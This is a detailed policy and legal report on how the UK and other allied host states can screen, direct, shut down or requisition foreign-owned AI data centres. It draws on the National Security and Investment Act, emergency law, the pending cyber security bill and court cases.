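# Allied governments' powers over foreign-owned AI data centres on their soil

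## Who can give orders to an AI data centre abroad

An AI data centre is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence systems. Most of the largest are in the United States, but American companies also build or rent them in allied countries, including the United Kingdom, Canada, Norway, Japan and Australia. The host state, the country where the site is located, can make laws that apply to it, whoever owns it. With the right statute, the Norwegian government could forbid the sale of a data centre in Norway, order its operator to switch off the machines, or take over the site, as it could with a refinery or a port. The company behind the site may also have to obey its home state, the country where it is based, which for most of the largest firms is the United States.

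A host government's practical power over a foreign-owned AI data centre depends on what its laws allow, how quickly it can use them, and whether its officials could make use of the chips after taking control of the site. These questions matter to the AI policy debate over whether the most powerful data centres should be located only in the United States or also in close allied countries.

### What an AI cluster consists of

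The core of such a site is an AI cluster, a large group of AI chips linked so that they can train or run a model together. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, describes the parts. The chips sit in cabinets called racks. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes and ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Air cannot carry off that much heat, so liquid coolant runs through metal plates mounted on the chips, and large chillers outside release the heat. Electricity comes from the grid, a power plant on the site, or both, and backup generators, usually diesel, take over if the main supply fails.

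Electricity is the scarcest of these inputs, so engineers state the size of a site in megawatts. They usually count only IT power, which is the power supplied to the computers; cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50%. By this measure, the largest known site in late 2026 is Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 megawatts, according to Epoch AI. Distance from users matters much less. A signal travels from Texas to Tokyo in about 50 milliseconds, while a model may take ten seconds to write a long answer, so a cluster in northern Norway can serve customers almost anywhere.

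The rest of a cluster is harder to see. Software divides the work among the chips, and passwords and cryptographic keys control who can use the cluster. The model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are stored as files, and anyone with a usable copy can run the model. Unlike the racks, the weights can leave the country over a fibre cable, and a company will normally keep copies elsewhere. Data centres employ few people for the money invested. *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for British members of parliament, gives the example of a £10 billion campus at Blyth in Northumberland, which has room for up to ten data centres and is expected to create 400 permanent jobs on site. Some of the people who know a cluster best may never visit the host state.

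An AI data centre may involve three different companies: an owner that holds the site, an operator that runs the machines, and a tenant that rents the computing power. Sometimes one cloud company, such as Microsoft or Google, fills the first two roles and part of the third, but often the roles are split between companies. At Narvik in northern Norway, the builder Hent has contracts for three buildings with a combined 100 megawatts, due for completion in 2027. The company behind the site is Nscale and its customer is OpenAI, as Fenstad (2026) reported in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*. Nscale is British, and Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bloomberg*, a Norwegian news item, describes it as the second-largest holding of the Norwegian group Aker. Nscale has formed a joint venture with Nordkraft, a regional energy group, to manage the facilities, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale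 sets up Narvik data centre management JV*. The Norwegian government might therefore have to address an order about the site to a British firm, a part-Norwegian joint venture or an American tenant, depending on what it wanted done.

What an order can achieve depends on who receives it. In a co-location data centre, customers install their own equipment in rented space. The site operator is responsible for physical security and the power supply, and the customer is responsible for the computers, according to the House of Commons Library's *Data centres* (2025), an earlier edition of the parliamentary briefing. The operator could therefore cut the power but could not say what the computers were doing. Outsiders often do not know who the customer is.

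### Territory and nationality

Of the grounds on which international law lets a state make rules about people and things, territory and nationality matter most here. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, the American Law Institute's summary of the law, recognises a state's jurisdiction over conduct and things within its territory, and over the activities of its nationals "outside as well as within its territory". The fourth edition keeps the territorial rule and applies it to persons, property and conduct, as quoted in H2O's *Territorial Principle*, a page of an open legal casebook. So the host state may regulate a data centre because it is on its territory, and the home state may regulate the company that runs it because the company is its national.

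The operator of an AI data centre abroad can be subject to orders from both the host government and its home government, and neither government's authority cancels the other's. For example, the host government might order an American operator to keep a cluster running for the country's hospitals, while the US government orders the operator to stop serving that country. Each order may be lawful under the law of the government that issued it, but the operator cannot obey both.

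Both rules concern the right to make law, which lawyers separate from the right to enforce it. A state may not send police or inspectors into another country without that country's consent. The host can therefore enforce its orders at the gate of the data centre, whereas the home state has to work on the head office, the executives and the bank accounts, and rely on the company to pass the order down. For some purposes that works well. The United States and China both have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever in the world they store it, as Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) note in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*

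A subsidiary registered in Norway is legally a Norwegian company, even if a Californian firm owns every share, and the US government would normally act through the parent. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, follows Hawkins and colleagues in dividing control over computing into three levels: the territory where the machines are located, the nationality of the provider, and the nationality of the chip vendor. Even a data centre whose owner, operator and tenants are all local would depend on US export rules for new American chips.

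### How much foreign capacity American companies run

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how often the two kinds of jurisdiction overlap. In mid-2024 they searched for data centre projects in 193 countries by asking an AI search tool the same question about each country, then checked every entry they recorded by hand. They listed 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, all outside the United States, with a combined value of about $360 billion. For each project they looked for the operator, defined as a company that either ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it.

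American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these were large and accounted for 48% of the investment value. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, the American shares were 27% of projects and 56% of value. Projects run by Chinese companies accounted for 5% of total value, and those run by host-country operators for 11%. Richardson and colleagues use investment value as a stand-in for computing capacity because chip counts are public for few projects.

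Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 36% of the value. The American share of the sample would stay at 48% if American firms run none of that part, and would rise to 84% if they run all of it. Where the operator is known, American firms account for about 75% of the value. Data collection stopped in the third quarter of 2024, although the final version came out in July 2026, and the list mixes working sites with planned ones that may never be built. The count also leaves out American tenants, so a site like Narvik, where the American company is the customer, would not add to the American share.

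The study also estimates how much of the world's computing capacity Washington might claim jurisdiction over, either by territory or through an operator. An industry analysis by Synergy Research Group puts 54% of that capacity inside the United States. Adding 48% of the remaining 46% gives 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48), or about 76%. This figure extrapolates to the whole world from a sample with large gaps, and the study warns that it may be too high because Chinese data are missing. It still seems sound enough as a rough indication that American legal claims extend well beyond American soil.

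A government with a legal claim over a cluster may still be unable to restrict its use. According to the study, whether it can depends on its power to enforce, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. The study applies this mainly to countries that build data centres at home in the hope of digital independence and then hand them to foreign operators. The same limits apply to the United States, which cannot send marshals to enforce an order at a data centre in Narvik. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) similarly distinguishes legal sovereignty, meaning jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, the ability to observe a system and act on it. A host government may have extensive legal sovereignty but very little operational sovereignty.

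### Three kinds of power

The legal tools of a host government differ in when it can use them and in what it holds afterwards.

Investment screening lets a government review investors' purchases or new businesses, and block them or attach conditions. When a member of parliament asked about threats to data centres, the British minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets the government intervene in or block investments (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Data Centres*). Something has to trigger screening, normally a transaction. The government therefore gets repeated chances to act on a site that is sold every few years, but may get only one chance, or none, if an American company builds a site for itself and keeps it. Blocking a deal also does not give the government use of the machines, and only prevents the investor from getting them.

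A power of direction lets a minister or regulator order a company to take or stop an action, for example to repair a security flaw, refuse a customer or shut down. The company keeps its property, but the government depends on it to carry out the order, and a fine may be the only remedy if it refuses. Some laws therefore add a step-in power, which lets officials act on the company's systems themselves when the company cannot or will not carry out the order.

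Requisition goes further, letting the state take or use the property, usually temporarily and with compensation. In theory this is the strongest power, but a right to take racks and buildings does not settle whether the engineers must keep working or whether the tenant must hand over its encryption keys.

Designating a sector as critical infrastructure officially recognises it as essential, but does not by itself give a government a fourth power over it. Britain gave data centres this status in September 2024, alongside water and energy. In the ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *Designation of UK Data Infrastructure as Critical National Infrastructure* (2024), the government promised better "visibility and engagement" with the industry. The sector got a dedicated team of officials, priority access to security agencies and an exemption from planned emergency power cuts, which if anything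 makes data centres less likely to go offline. The House of Commons Library points out that the designation imposed no new requirements.

Only a statute can impose legal duties. Eighteen months after the designation, the UK Government's policy paper *Data centres* (March 2026) acknowledged that there were still no minimum requirements for cyber security or resilience. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would set them for most data centres of one megawatt or more, and let the regulator Ofcom inspect sites, order interim security measures and impose fines. The bill was not yet law in early December 2026, and the House of Lords was due to consider Commons amendments on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

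### A test case

Statutes this different are easier to compare when applied to the same site. The hypothetical site used here is a cluster with 500 megawatts of IT power in each of the five countries. Its owner is a company registered in the host state, its operator is American, and its only tenant is an American AI company.

A site this large is plausible. The fifth-largest data centre in Epoch AI's late-2026 list has 636 megawatts, and the British government has designated five zones for sites of more than 500 megawatts. Clark and colleagues estimate that all the data centres now in the United Kingdom total about 2,000 megawatts, so this one would equal a quarter of them. If it had as much computing power per megawatt as OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, it would match about 620,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the usual unit of comparison. Epoch AI's cost model for a typical American site twice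 this size gives $8.5 million per megawatt a year. At that rate, the cluster would cost a little over $4 billion a year.

Whether the host government could stop a data centre's sale depends partly on which transactions its screening law covers. The simplest case is a foreign buyer acquiring the local owner. But control may also change when an investor from a third country buys the American operator in a deal signed entirely in the United States, or when the tenant transfers its lease to another company. A law that covers only the purchase of local shares would not apply to either of the last two cases.

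If intruders were copying a model, a government might have about a day at most to order the cluster shut, but many legal procedures take weeks because they require notices and rights of reply. Cutting the grid connection would only start the backup generators, so an orderly shutdown needs someone who controls the site, most obviously the operator.

A host government might also want to reserve a third of the data centre's capacity, for example for its own scientists or armed forces. That third is about 167 megawatts and, on Epoch AI's figures, costs some $1.4 billion a year to provide, which gives an idea of the compensation at stake. The government might get it cheaply by making it a condition of approving the investment, before construction begins. Later, it would need either a power of direction broad enough to make a company serve a customer it did not choose, or a requisition law that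 covers part of a working data centre while the tenant uses the rest.

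## Investment screening in the United Kingdom

Under the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, most of which came into force in January 2022, a British minister can block the sale of a data centre, undo it after completion, or attach conditions to it if the sale creates a risk to national security. The Act covers British as well as foreign buyers. The Investment Security Unit, a team of officials, examines the cases. The unit moved from the Cabinet Office to the business department in July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister, according to *UK Investment Screening* (2026), a review by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner.

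All of these powers depend on what the Act calls a trigger event, in which someone gains control of a company or an asset. Without one, the minister cannot use the Act, however worrying the site is.

### Which deals count

An investor in a company triggers the Act by raising its shareholding or voting rights from 25% or less to more than 25%, from 50% or less to more than 50%, or from below 75% to 75% or more. An investor also triggers it by gaining enough votes to pass or block company resolutions, or "material influence" over the company's policy, which has no fixed percentage. The UK Government's running list, *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022), includes an order on the purchase of 24.5% of the telecoms company BT, just under the lowest threshold.

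A foreign company counts as a target if it carries on activities in the United Kingdom or supplies goods or services to people there. The government has issued an order on TransDigm's purchase of Iceman Holdco, although both companies are American.

Section 7 of the Act defines assets as land, movable property, and ideas, information or techniques with economic value. Under section 9, a person gains control of an asset by acquiring a right or interest that lets them use it, or direct how others use it, to a greater extent than before. A company that buys the land under a data centre or takes a lease of the building meets that test.

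The parties to most deals can choose whether to notify the government. They must do so only when an investor crosses a shareholding or voting threshold in a company that works in one of 17 sensitive areas, such as defence, energy or data infrastructure. The law firm Reed Smith points out that completing such a deal without approval is a crime, and the Act also makes the deal void. Buyers do not have to notify the government of asset purchases or of stakes that give them only material influence. Some do so anyway, because clearance removes the risk of a forced sale later.

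### From call-in to final order

To open a full security review, the minister "calls in" a deal by sending the buyer a notice. The minister only needs to reasonably suspect that a trigger event has happened, or is planned or under way, and may create a security risk. The notice must be sent within six months of the government becoming aware of the deal and within five years of the deal itself, although the five-year limit does not apply if the buyer ignored a duty to notify. Each trigger event can be called in only once. After the minister clears a deal, the government cannot reopen it, even if relations with the buyer's country worsen, unless someone gave the government false or misleading information.

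The High Court's judgment in *R (FTDI Holding Ltd) v Chancellor of Duchy of Lancaster* (2025) sets out the timetable after a call-in. The minister has 30 working days to decide, can add another 45, and can extend the review beyond that only with the buyer's agreement. If the parties notified the deal, officials will already have had 30 working days to decide whether to call it in.

Officials use most of this time. In the year to March 2026, they took an average of 11 working days to accept a mandatory notification as complete, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner. Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026), a digest of the official figures, puts the average time from acceptance to call-in at 29 working days and from call-in to final order at 69. These averages add up to 109 working days, or about five months.

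A buyer could move staff, equipment or data abroad during a five-month review, so the Act lets the minister make an interim order in the meantime. In the case of FTDI, a British chip designer, the interim order barred the company and its buyer from taking steps that might frustrate a final decision, and required them to submit statements of compliance. The minister can make an interim order only after calling in a deal. If no deal is under way, the government needs other laws to give orders to a data centre.

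Under section 26, the minister may make a final order only if satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that a trigger event has happened or is planned and that it creates a risk to national security. The minister must also reasonably consider the order's provisions necessary and proportionate for dealing with that risk. An order can require a person to do, or not to do, particular things. It can also appoint someone "to conduct or supervise the conduct of activities", with whatever powers the order specifies. The Act sets no maximum duration for an order.

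An order can also apply to conduct abroad by British nationals, British residents, British companies, or anyone carrying on business in the United Kingdom. An American firm that operates a British data centre carries on business there, so an order could cover what its engineers in California do remotely to the machines.

On this wording, the minister could approve the purchase of a data centre on condition that the buyer refuse certain customers, or accept a government appointee in the control room for as long as the site runs. The word "conduct" suggests that the appointee could even run part of the operation. The known examples are milder. The FTDI order provided for one trustee to monitor compliance and another to handle a forced sale. An order in a case involving Ligeance and Sichuan put a government observer on a subsidiary's board, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security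 Review* (2026).

Anyone who disobeys an order without a reasonable excuse risks up to five years in prison. The fine for a business can reach £10 million or 5% of turnover, whichever is higher. For a cloud company with $300 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine would be $15 billion, several times the yearly cost of the 500-megawatt cluster in the test case.

### Sites that nobody buys

The main gap in the Act, though narrower than it first appears, concerns data centres built without anyone acquiring a company or land. For example, an American company might build one for its own use on land it already owns in Northumberland.

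Buying or leasing a plot is itself a trigger event, but the Act covers only trigger events from 12 November 2020 onwards, so the government cannot use it to call in a land purchase made in 2019. A company that bought its plot in 2024 and starts building in 2027 could still receive a call-in notice, because five years have not passed since the purchase. The six-month limit might not prevent this, because the High Court held in the FTDI case that the six months start only when the responsible officials know of a deal and realise that it may need investigation.

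The Act may also let ministers review purchases of equipment. Chips and racks are movable property, so on a literal reading the Act covers every shipment of them that a company buys for a British site. The minister would still have to explain how the purchase created a risk to national security. In the policy statement required by section 3, ministers have said they expect to call in purchases of assets only rarely.

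A licence can also trigger investment screening. The UK Government's *Acquisition of control over an 80 megawatt battery energy storage system* (2024) describes a final order made in August 2024 about a battery site. KXP Immingham gained control of the battery through a generation licence from the energy regulator, Ofgem, rather than a purchase. A data centre doesn't need such a licence to run computers, but might need one to generate electricity if it has its own large power plant. The order also bound any "power offtaker" (a firm that takes the battery's electricity) appointed for the site. A minister could use similar wording to bind a data centre's future tenants without knowing who they will be.

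The gap therefore matters most for a rich company that builds on land it has held for years, with its own money and for its own use. A developer that leases its site, brings in a local partner or sells a stake to pay for the chips will probably create at least one trigger event.

### The data centre reform

The government can also call in only deals it knows about, and many data centre deals currently carry no duty to notify. The data infrastructure rules, one of the 17 sets, focus on companies that handle data for public authorities. A data centre company may also fall under the communications rules, for example if it provides a public communications network or service and has a British turnover of at least £50 million, as Reed Smith's *National Security Investment Act 2021 impact on data center transactions* explains. A cluster that serves a single private AI company might meet neither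 description.

In March 2026 ministers decided to close most of this gap. The consultation response, the UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), confirmed a plan to add all "third-party operated" data centres to the data infrastructure rules, along with certain cloud and managed service providers. Several respondents had asked ministers to exempt less important sites. Ministers refused, because a threshold might leave out small data centres that do vital work, and because one buyer could buy many sites that each fell below it.

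The change is not yet law because it needs secondary legislation, which ministers promised for later in 2026. In July, the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026) still said the government intended to lay the legislation before Parliament. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner listed the legislation as forthcoming in September, and the government appears to have announced no regulations by early December.

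The phrase "third-party operated" should cover a firm that runs a data centre for customers. A company that owns and runs one only to train its own models may fall outside it, depending on the final text. In any case, the reform adds only a duty to notify and creates no new trigger events, so a company building on its own land would be in the same position as before.

Unlike the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Germany use size thresholds. Since 2020, Dutch telecommunications law has required notice from a buyer who would gain control of a data centre provider with more than 50 megawatts of power capacity. Control can start at 30% of the votes. In Germany, a buyer from outside the European Union must report the purchase of 10% or more of the votes in an operator of critical infrastructure, and rules that took effect in 2022 set the threshold for co-location data centres at 3.5 megawatts.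 The German threshold is low enough to cover many ordinary commercial sites, while the Dutch one covers only the largest providers. The test-case cluster is ten times the Dutch threshold, so the British refusal to set a minimum makes little difference for AI sites of that size.

### How often ministers intervene

The government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, up from 1,143 the year before. Of these, 1,135 were mandatory and 147 voluntary, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). The other 42 were retrospective, from buyers who had completed deals without the approval they needed, and none of those buyers received a penalty.

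Officials finished reviewing 1,220 notifications and called in 54 of them, or 4.4%. They made 60 call-ins in total that year, so about six concerned deals that nobody had notified. The government issued nine final orders, compared with 17 the year before, blocking one deal and allowing the other eight with conditions. By September 2026 it had blocked only eight deals since the Act came into force.

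Investors associated with the United States took part in 28% of accepted notifications and 23% of call-ins. That is roughly 14 call-ins from about 350 notifications, or 4%, close to the average for all investors. Chinese investors accounted for 30% of call-ins but only a small fraction of notifications. American acquirers were involved in two of the nine final orders and Chinese acquirers in three.

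American buyers seem to get neither extra scrutiny nor favourable treatment. A parliamentary committee proposed a fast track for accredited "allied" capital, but the government rejected the idea, according to Paul, Weiss' *UK Government Confirms Changes to NSIA Mandatory Notification Sectors*.

These figures are weak evidence of how ministers would treat the sale of an AI cluster. Three of the nine orders concerned data infrastructure, but no title on the government's list up to April 2026 describes the purchase of a data centre. The closest precedents come from quantum computing, where American companies have also bought British firms.

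### What American buyers have had to accept

In September 2025 the American company IonQ was about to buy all of Oxford Ionics, a British firm that builds quantum computers from electrically trapped atoms. The minister allowed the purchase on two conditions, set out in the UK Government's *Acquisition of Oxford Ionics Limited by IonQ Inc* (2025). The companies must keep current and future generations of the hardware in the United Kingdom, so that independent experts can assess it on request for government programmes. They must also keep the firm's science, engineering and infrastructure work in the country, including qualified staff, physical and intellectual property, and manufacturing capacity.

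The government's stated reason was Oxford Ionics' leading role in developing advanced quantum computers, and it did not accuse IonQ of planning harm. Ministers read the Act to mean that losing a valuable capability to a friendly country can be a risk to national security. IonQ accepted the terms and completed the purchase within days, as The Quantum Insider's *IonQ Completes Acquisition of Oxford Ionics, Rapidly Accelerating Its Quantum Computing Roadmap* (2025) reported.

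In December 2025, the UK Government went further by attaching production and supply conditions to the purchase of Oxford Nanoscience by a company in the American group Quantum Design. Oxford Nanoscience makes dilution refrigerators, which cool quantum computers to very low temperatures. The order, *Acquisition of 100% of shareholding in Oxford Nanoscience Limited* (2025), requires the companies to keep the ability to make the refrigerators in the United Kingdom and to continue supplying and servicing them for current and future government projects, "subject to funding on reasonable commercial terms".

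Given these precedents, a minister could plausibly require the American buyer of a British data centre to keep the chips, and enough engineers to run them, in the country. The refrigerator order is also a model for reserving computing power for the state, since it obliges a private company to serve a particular customer. But the government has to pay a commercial price, so on those terms a third of the test-case cluster would still cost it roughly the $1.4 billion a year estimated earlier.

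Section 26 also makes it harder to reserve computing capacity, because a condition on a deal must address a risk that the deal itself creates. If a British owner has been renting machines to the armed forces, a foreign takeover could threaten that supply, and the Act would allow a condition requiring the new owner to continue it. If the state has never used the machines, a minister would find it harder to argue that the sale puts anything at risk. A minister cannot make an order simply to get more computing power for British scientists.

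### How far the courts defer to ministers

An owner normally has 28 days to ask the High Court to review a final order. The FTDI case shows that such challenges are hard to win.

Future Technology Devices International (FTDI) designs chips for USB connections. It was founded in Glasgow, but its managers have worked from Singapore since the early 2010s. In December 2021, a month before the Act came into force, funds managed by JAC Capital, a Chinese state-backed private equity firm, bought 80.2% of FTDI through a holding company.

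The government nearly missed the purchase of FTDI. In 2022 an official looking into a rumoured bid for FTDI by a different Chinese company opened a public register that named the new owner and gave the date of the change. She was concentrating on the other bid and did not realise what the entry meant. The head of the unit learned of the purchase in May 2023. On 22 November, the last permitted day, the government emailed the call-in notice to FTDI and asked it to pass the notice on to its owner.

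In November 2024 the minister ordered the holding company to sell its whole stake, on the ground that JAC Capital could use its control to disrupt critical infrastructure containing FTDI products. Before the order, the owner and FTDI had told officials that FTDI had very few British customers and could not manipulate its products after selling them. They had also proposed measures short of a sale. The Treasury had disagreed with the plan too.

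The owner challenged the order on six grounds, and the court rejected five of them in July 2025. The judges said they had to decide for themselves whether the order was proportionate, but they gave great weight to the minister's view of the risk because Parliament had entrusted that assessment to ministers and courts lack the expertise to make it. They accepted that conditions on FTDI's management would have reduced the risk, but also accepted the minister's judgement that only a sale would reduce it enough. Because some of the evidence was secret, specially appointed lawyers argued the owner's side in closed hearings that the owner could not attend.

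The Act requires an order to state the reasons for it, and the court agreed with the owner that the minister's statement was inadequate, finding it "largely formulaic" and uninformative. The court still upheld the order because internal documents showed that the minister had proper reasons at the time.

An American owner would have a stronger case on the facts than a company controlled by a Chinese state-backed fund. A minister might struggle to show that a sale was necessary if the owner came from a close ally and offered to accept supervision. But the judges' view of who should assess the risk did not depend on the owner's nationality. An American company would probably do better to negotiate with officials before an order than to sue afterwards.

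Compensation is also uncertain. In November 2025 the Court of Appeal dismissed a claim for full market value by LetterOne, an investment group that had to sell a British broadband company under the Act. CMS's *UK Court of Appeal rules no right to full compensation* points out that investors therefore bear the risk of large losses in a forced sale. The government approved the sale of the FTDI stake, to a company called Willow Vision, only in July 2026, again with conditions.

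### Could ministers stop the sale of the test site?

The owner of the 500-megawatt cluster is a British company, so a foreign investor who bought more than 25% of its shares would trigger the Act. The minister could then block the purchase or attach conditions, if the evidence of risk supported that. The investor may have no duty to notify under today's rules. The planned reform should create that duty if the final regulations cover a company that owns a data centre but leaves another firm to run it.

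The screening powers would also cover a sale of the American operator signed entirely in the United States, because the operator carries on activities in the United Kingdom. The British government could not physically prevent the signing, but it could order the operator not to give its new owner access to the British site, or require it to sell the British business. It could enforce either order against the operator's people and property in the United Kingdom.

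The outcome is less certain if the American tenant transfers its place to another company. A lease of the building, or an exclusive right to use particular machines, looks like control of an asset, but a contract for a quantity of computing power on whatever machines the operator chooses may not be. Even after the reform, neither transaction requires notification as long as no company changes hands. Officials might therefore not learn that a new company was using the cluster until months after it had started.

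## British powers to direct, shut down or requisition a data centre

The British government can use its screening powers only when a data centre is being sold, so they usually do not apply. Without a sale, it can use a very broad emergency law, which no government appears ever to have used. A cyber security bill that Parliament has almost finished debating would add much narrower powers. Ministers can also ask Parliament to pass a new law quickly, as they did for a steelworks in April 2025.

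Ordinary law would give the UK government no power to order British power or water companies to act if state-backed hackers were inside their networks, according to *Power to direct regulated entities*, the government's policy paper on the bill, last updated in March 2026. The same is true of data centres.

### The Civil Contingencies Act

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make temporary laws, called emergency regulations, before Parliament has voted on them. Normally the King makes them on ministers' advice. If arranging for the King to make them would cause serious delay, a senior minister, such as the prime minister or a secretary of state, can make them alone, so the first regulations could take effect within hours.

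There must first be an emergency, which section 19 defines as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the United Kingdom or one of its regions, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Only these harms count as damage to human welfare under the Act: loss of life, illness or injury, homelessness, damage to property, and disruption of transport, health services, communications, or supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel. The event can happen abroad, and it is enough that it "may cause" one of these harms.

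An AI agent that was breaking into hospital systems from machines in Britain would easily fit this definition. The theft of a model fits it badly, because copying a file destroys nothing and espionage by a foreign state is neither war nor terrorism. A minister would have to argue that the thieves might use the model to do something on the list, such as attacking the electricity grid. A minister could make that argument with evidence about the thieves and what the model can do, but gathering the evidence takes time, and the copying might take only a day. A shortage of computing power for British scientists would not be an emergency under any reading of the definition.

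Section 21 sets three further conditions. The emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen; new rules must be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect of it; and the need for them must be urgent. Ministers may duplicate a power in another law only if relying on that law would risk serious delay or might not be effective enough. Once the cyber security bill is in force, they would therefore have to explain why an order under it would risk such a delay or might not be effective enough.

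If the conditions are met, the regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could. Examples in section 22 include the requisition, confiscation or destruction of property "with or without compensation", bans on specified activities, and orders that require a person or body to perform a function. In a pandemic, regulations could reserve a third of the test-case cluster for vaccine research and require the operator's British staff to keep it running. During an attack, they could forbid the operator from running a particular model, or let officials enter the building and switch everything off.

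The Act also limits these powers. Each regulation must be proportionate to the part of the emergency it addresses. Regulations cannot impose military service, ban strikes, or change the Human Rights Act. Any new offence can carry a maximum of three months in prison, compared with five years for breaching an order under the National Security and Investment Act. Three months is probably enough to make a site manager in Northumberland comply, but it would have little effect on an engineer in California who holds the passwords and whom British police could not arrest anyway.

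Ministers could not safely use the full power that the words "without compensation" appear to give them. Courts can quash emergency regulations that breach the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the possessions of companies as well as people. The European Court of Human Rights normally expects a state that takes property outright to pay a sum reasonably related to its value, though it is more tolerant of temporary controls on how an owner uses property. Without offering compensation, ministers would probably lose in court if they confiscated several billion dollars' worth of chips, but might well win if they only ordered a two-day shutdown.

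In two older British cases, the courts also upheld owners' claims to compensation, but Parliament later cancelled one of them. In 1916 the War Office took over De Keyser's Royal Hotel in London to house staff of the Royal Flying Corps. It claimed that the royal prerogative, the Crown's inherited power to act without a statute, let it do so without a legal duty to pay. The House of Lords, then the highest court, rejected this in 1920 because a statute already provided for taking land and paying for it, and the Crown could not avoid payment by invoking an older power. In 1964 the same court held that the Crown owed compensation to the Burmah Oil Company, whose installations British forces had destroyed in 1942 to keep them from the Japanese army. Parliament then passed the War Damage Act, which cancelled the company's right retroactively.

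Emergency regulations last for 30 days at most. Ministers must lay them before Parliament as soon as they reasonably can, and the regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Parliament can also amend them or end them early. Ministers may make new regulations when the old ones expire, but only if the conditions still hold. To keep a third of a cluster for a year, ministers would need thirteen sets in a row, and would have to show each time that the emergency was continuing and the need was still urgent.

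No government appears to have made such regulations since Parliament passed the Act, so nobody knows how the courts would treat them. Governments used the previous law, the Emergency Powers Act 1920, more readily, declaring twelve emergencies under it, mostly over strikes. In the Covid pandemic, ministers relied instead on public health law and on a new Coronavirus Act that went through Parliament in under a week. This suggests that ministers with even a few days to spare would rather ask Parliament for a specific new law, but they might not have that long if somebody were copying an AI model.

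### Which data centres the cyber security bill covers

The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill would give ministers a standing power to direct companies. It would amend 2018 regulations that impose security duties on essential services such as energy, transport and drinking water. Those regulations do not currently cover data centres, so the bill would attach legal duties to their status as critical national infrastructure for the first time.

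Whether it covers a site depends on the site's size. The general threshold is one megawatt of rated IT load, the power a site supplies to installed computers in normal operation. For an enterprise data centre, one that serves only the company that owns it, the threshold is 10 megawatts, according to the government's policy paper on data centres. Both thresholds are low by AI standards, since about ten standard Nvidia racks reach the lower one and about a hundred reach the higher one. Ministers could adjust the scope later.

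The bill would therefore cover an American company that builds a cluster on its own land to train its own models, which is the case investment screening is most likely to miss. The government plans to exempt services that the intelligence agencies provide and services that handle secret or top secret data for the state. If the armed forces rented part of a commercial cluster for classified work, the bill might cover only the rest of the building.

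Operators above the thresholds would have to take proportionate security measures, register with Ofcom within three months of their designation, and report serious incidents. Ofcom could inspect sites, demand information and interview staff. The basic registration details are names, addresses, contacts and representatives, but not customers, so Ofcom would have to ask who was using each site.

A company must send a first notification within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical agency for cyber attacks, would receive both. These deadlines are short by regulatory standards, but an intruder could move model weights to another country within the first 24 hours, so an operator could comply with the law and still report too late to prevent the theft.

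The bill defines a data centre service as the provision of a physical structure, with a hall for computers and the power, cooling and security that support them. This definition covers the owner or operator, but not a tenant that trains models on rented machines. A cloud company may fall under the regime separately as a digital service provider, but an AI developer that is only a customer may have no duties under it.

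### What a direction could require

Under the bill, a minister could direct a regulated company to take or refrain from a specified action within a set time. The minister could do so only if they considered that an actual or threatened security or operational compromise of a relevant network or information system created a risk to national security. They must also consider the direction necessary and proportionate, which would usually mean weighing the economic damage and looking for milder ways to get the same result.

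In the UK government's example, a hostile state has got into the network of an essential service and hides by using the system's own tools. The minister orders the company to search for the intruder and remove any it finds. But a duty to "refrain" could go much further. An order not to run any computing jobs until an investigation ends would in effect shut the data centre down, and a court might well find it proportionate if the alternative were the loss of a frontier model.

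The minister must consult the company first, unless doing so would harm national security. In a crisis, the minister could therefore issue a direction the same afternoon. The minister can also forbid the company to disclose a direction. British law might then bar an American operator from disclosing a direction that the US government would very much want to know about.

Parliament may not learn of a direction either. Ministers would normally have to lay a copy of each direction before Parliament, but not if publication would harm national security or unreasonably harm someone's commercial interests. In committee on 10 February 2026, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether some part of Parliament would be able to examine even redacted directions, and the minister answered "Yes". Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting)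 Debate* (2026) records that Spencer raised that answer again on a point of order two weeks later. Under the policy paper that the government updated in March, a minister could withhold a direction altogether, and the paper describes no other way for Parliament to see it.

A company that disobeyed would face a penalty of up to £17 million or 10% of its turnover, whichever is higher, plus up to £100,000 for each day it continued. Ten per cent is twice the maximum in the investment screening law. But ministers plan to presume that only the turnover of the company that received the direction counts, unless certain factors are present for including the rest of its group. Many data centres belong to a small local subsidiary, and if it turns over less than £170 million a year, the maximum would be £17 million plus any daily penalties.

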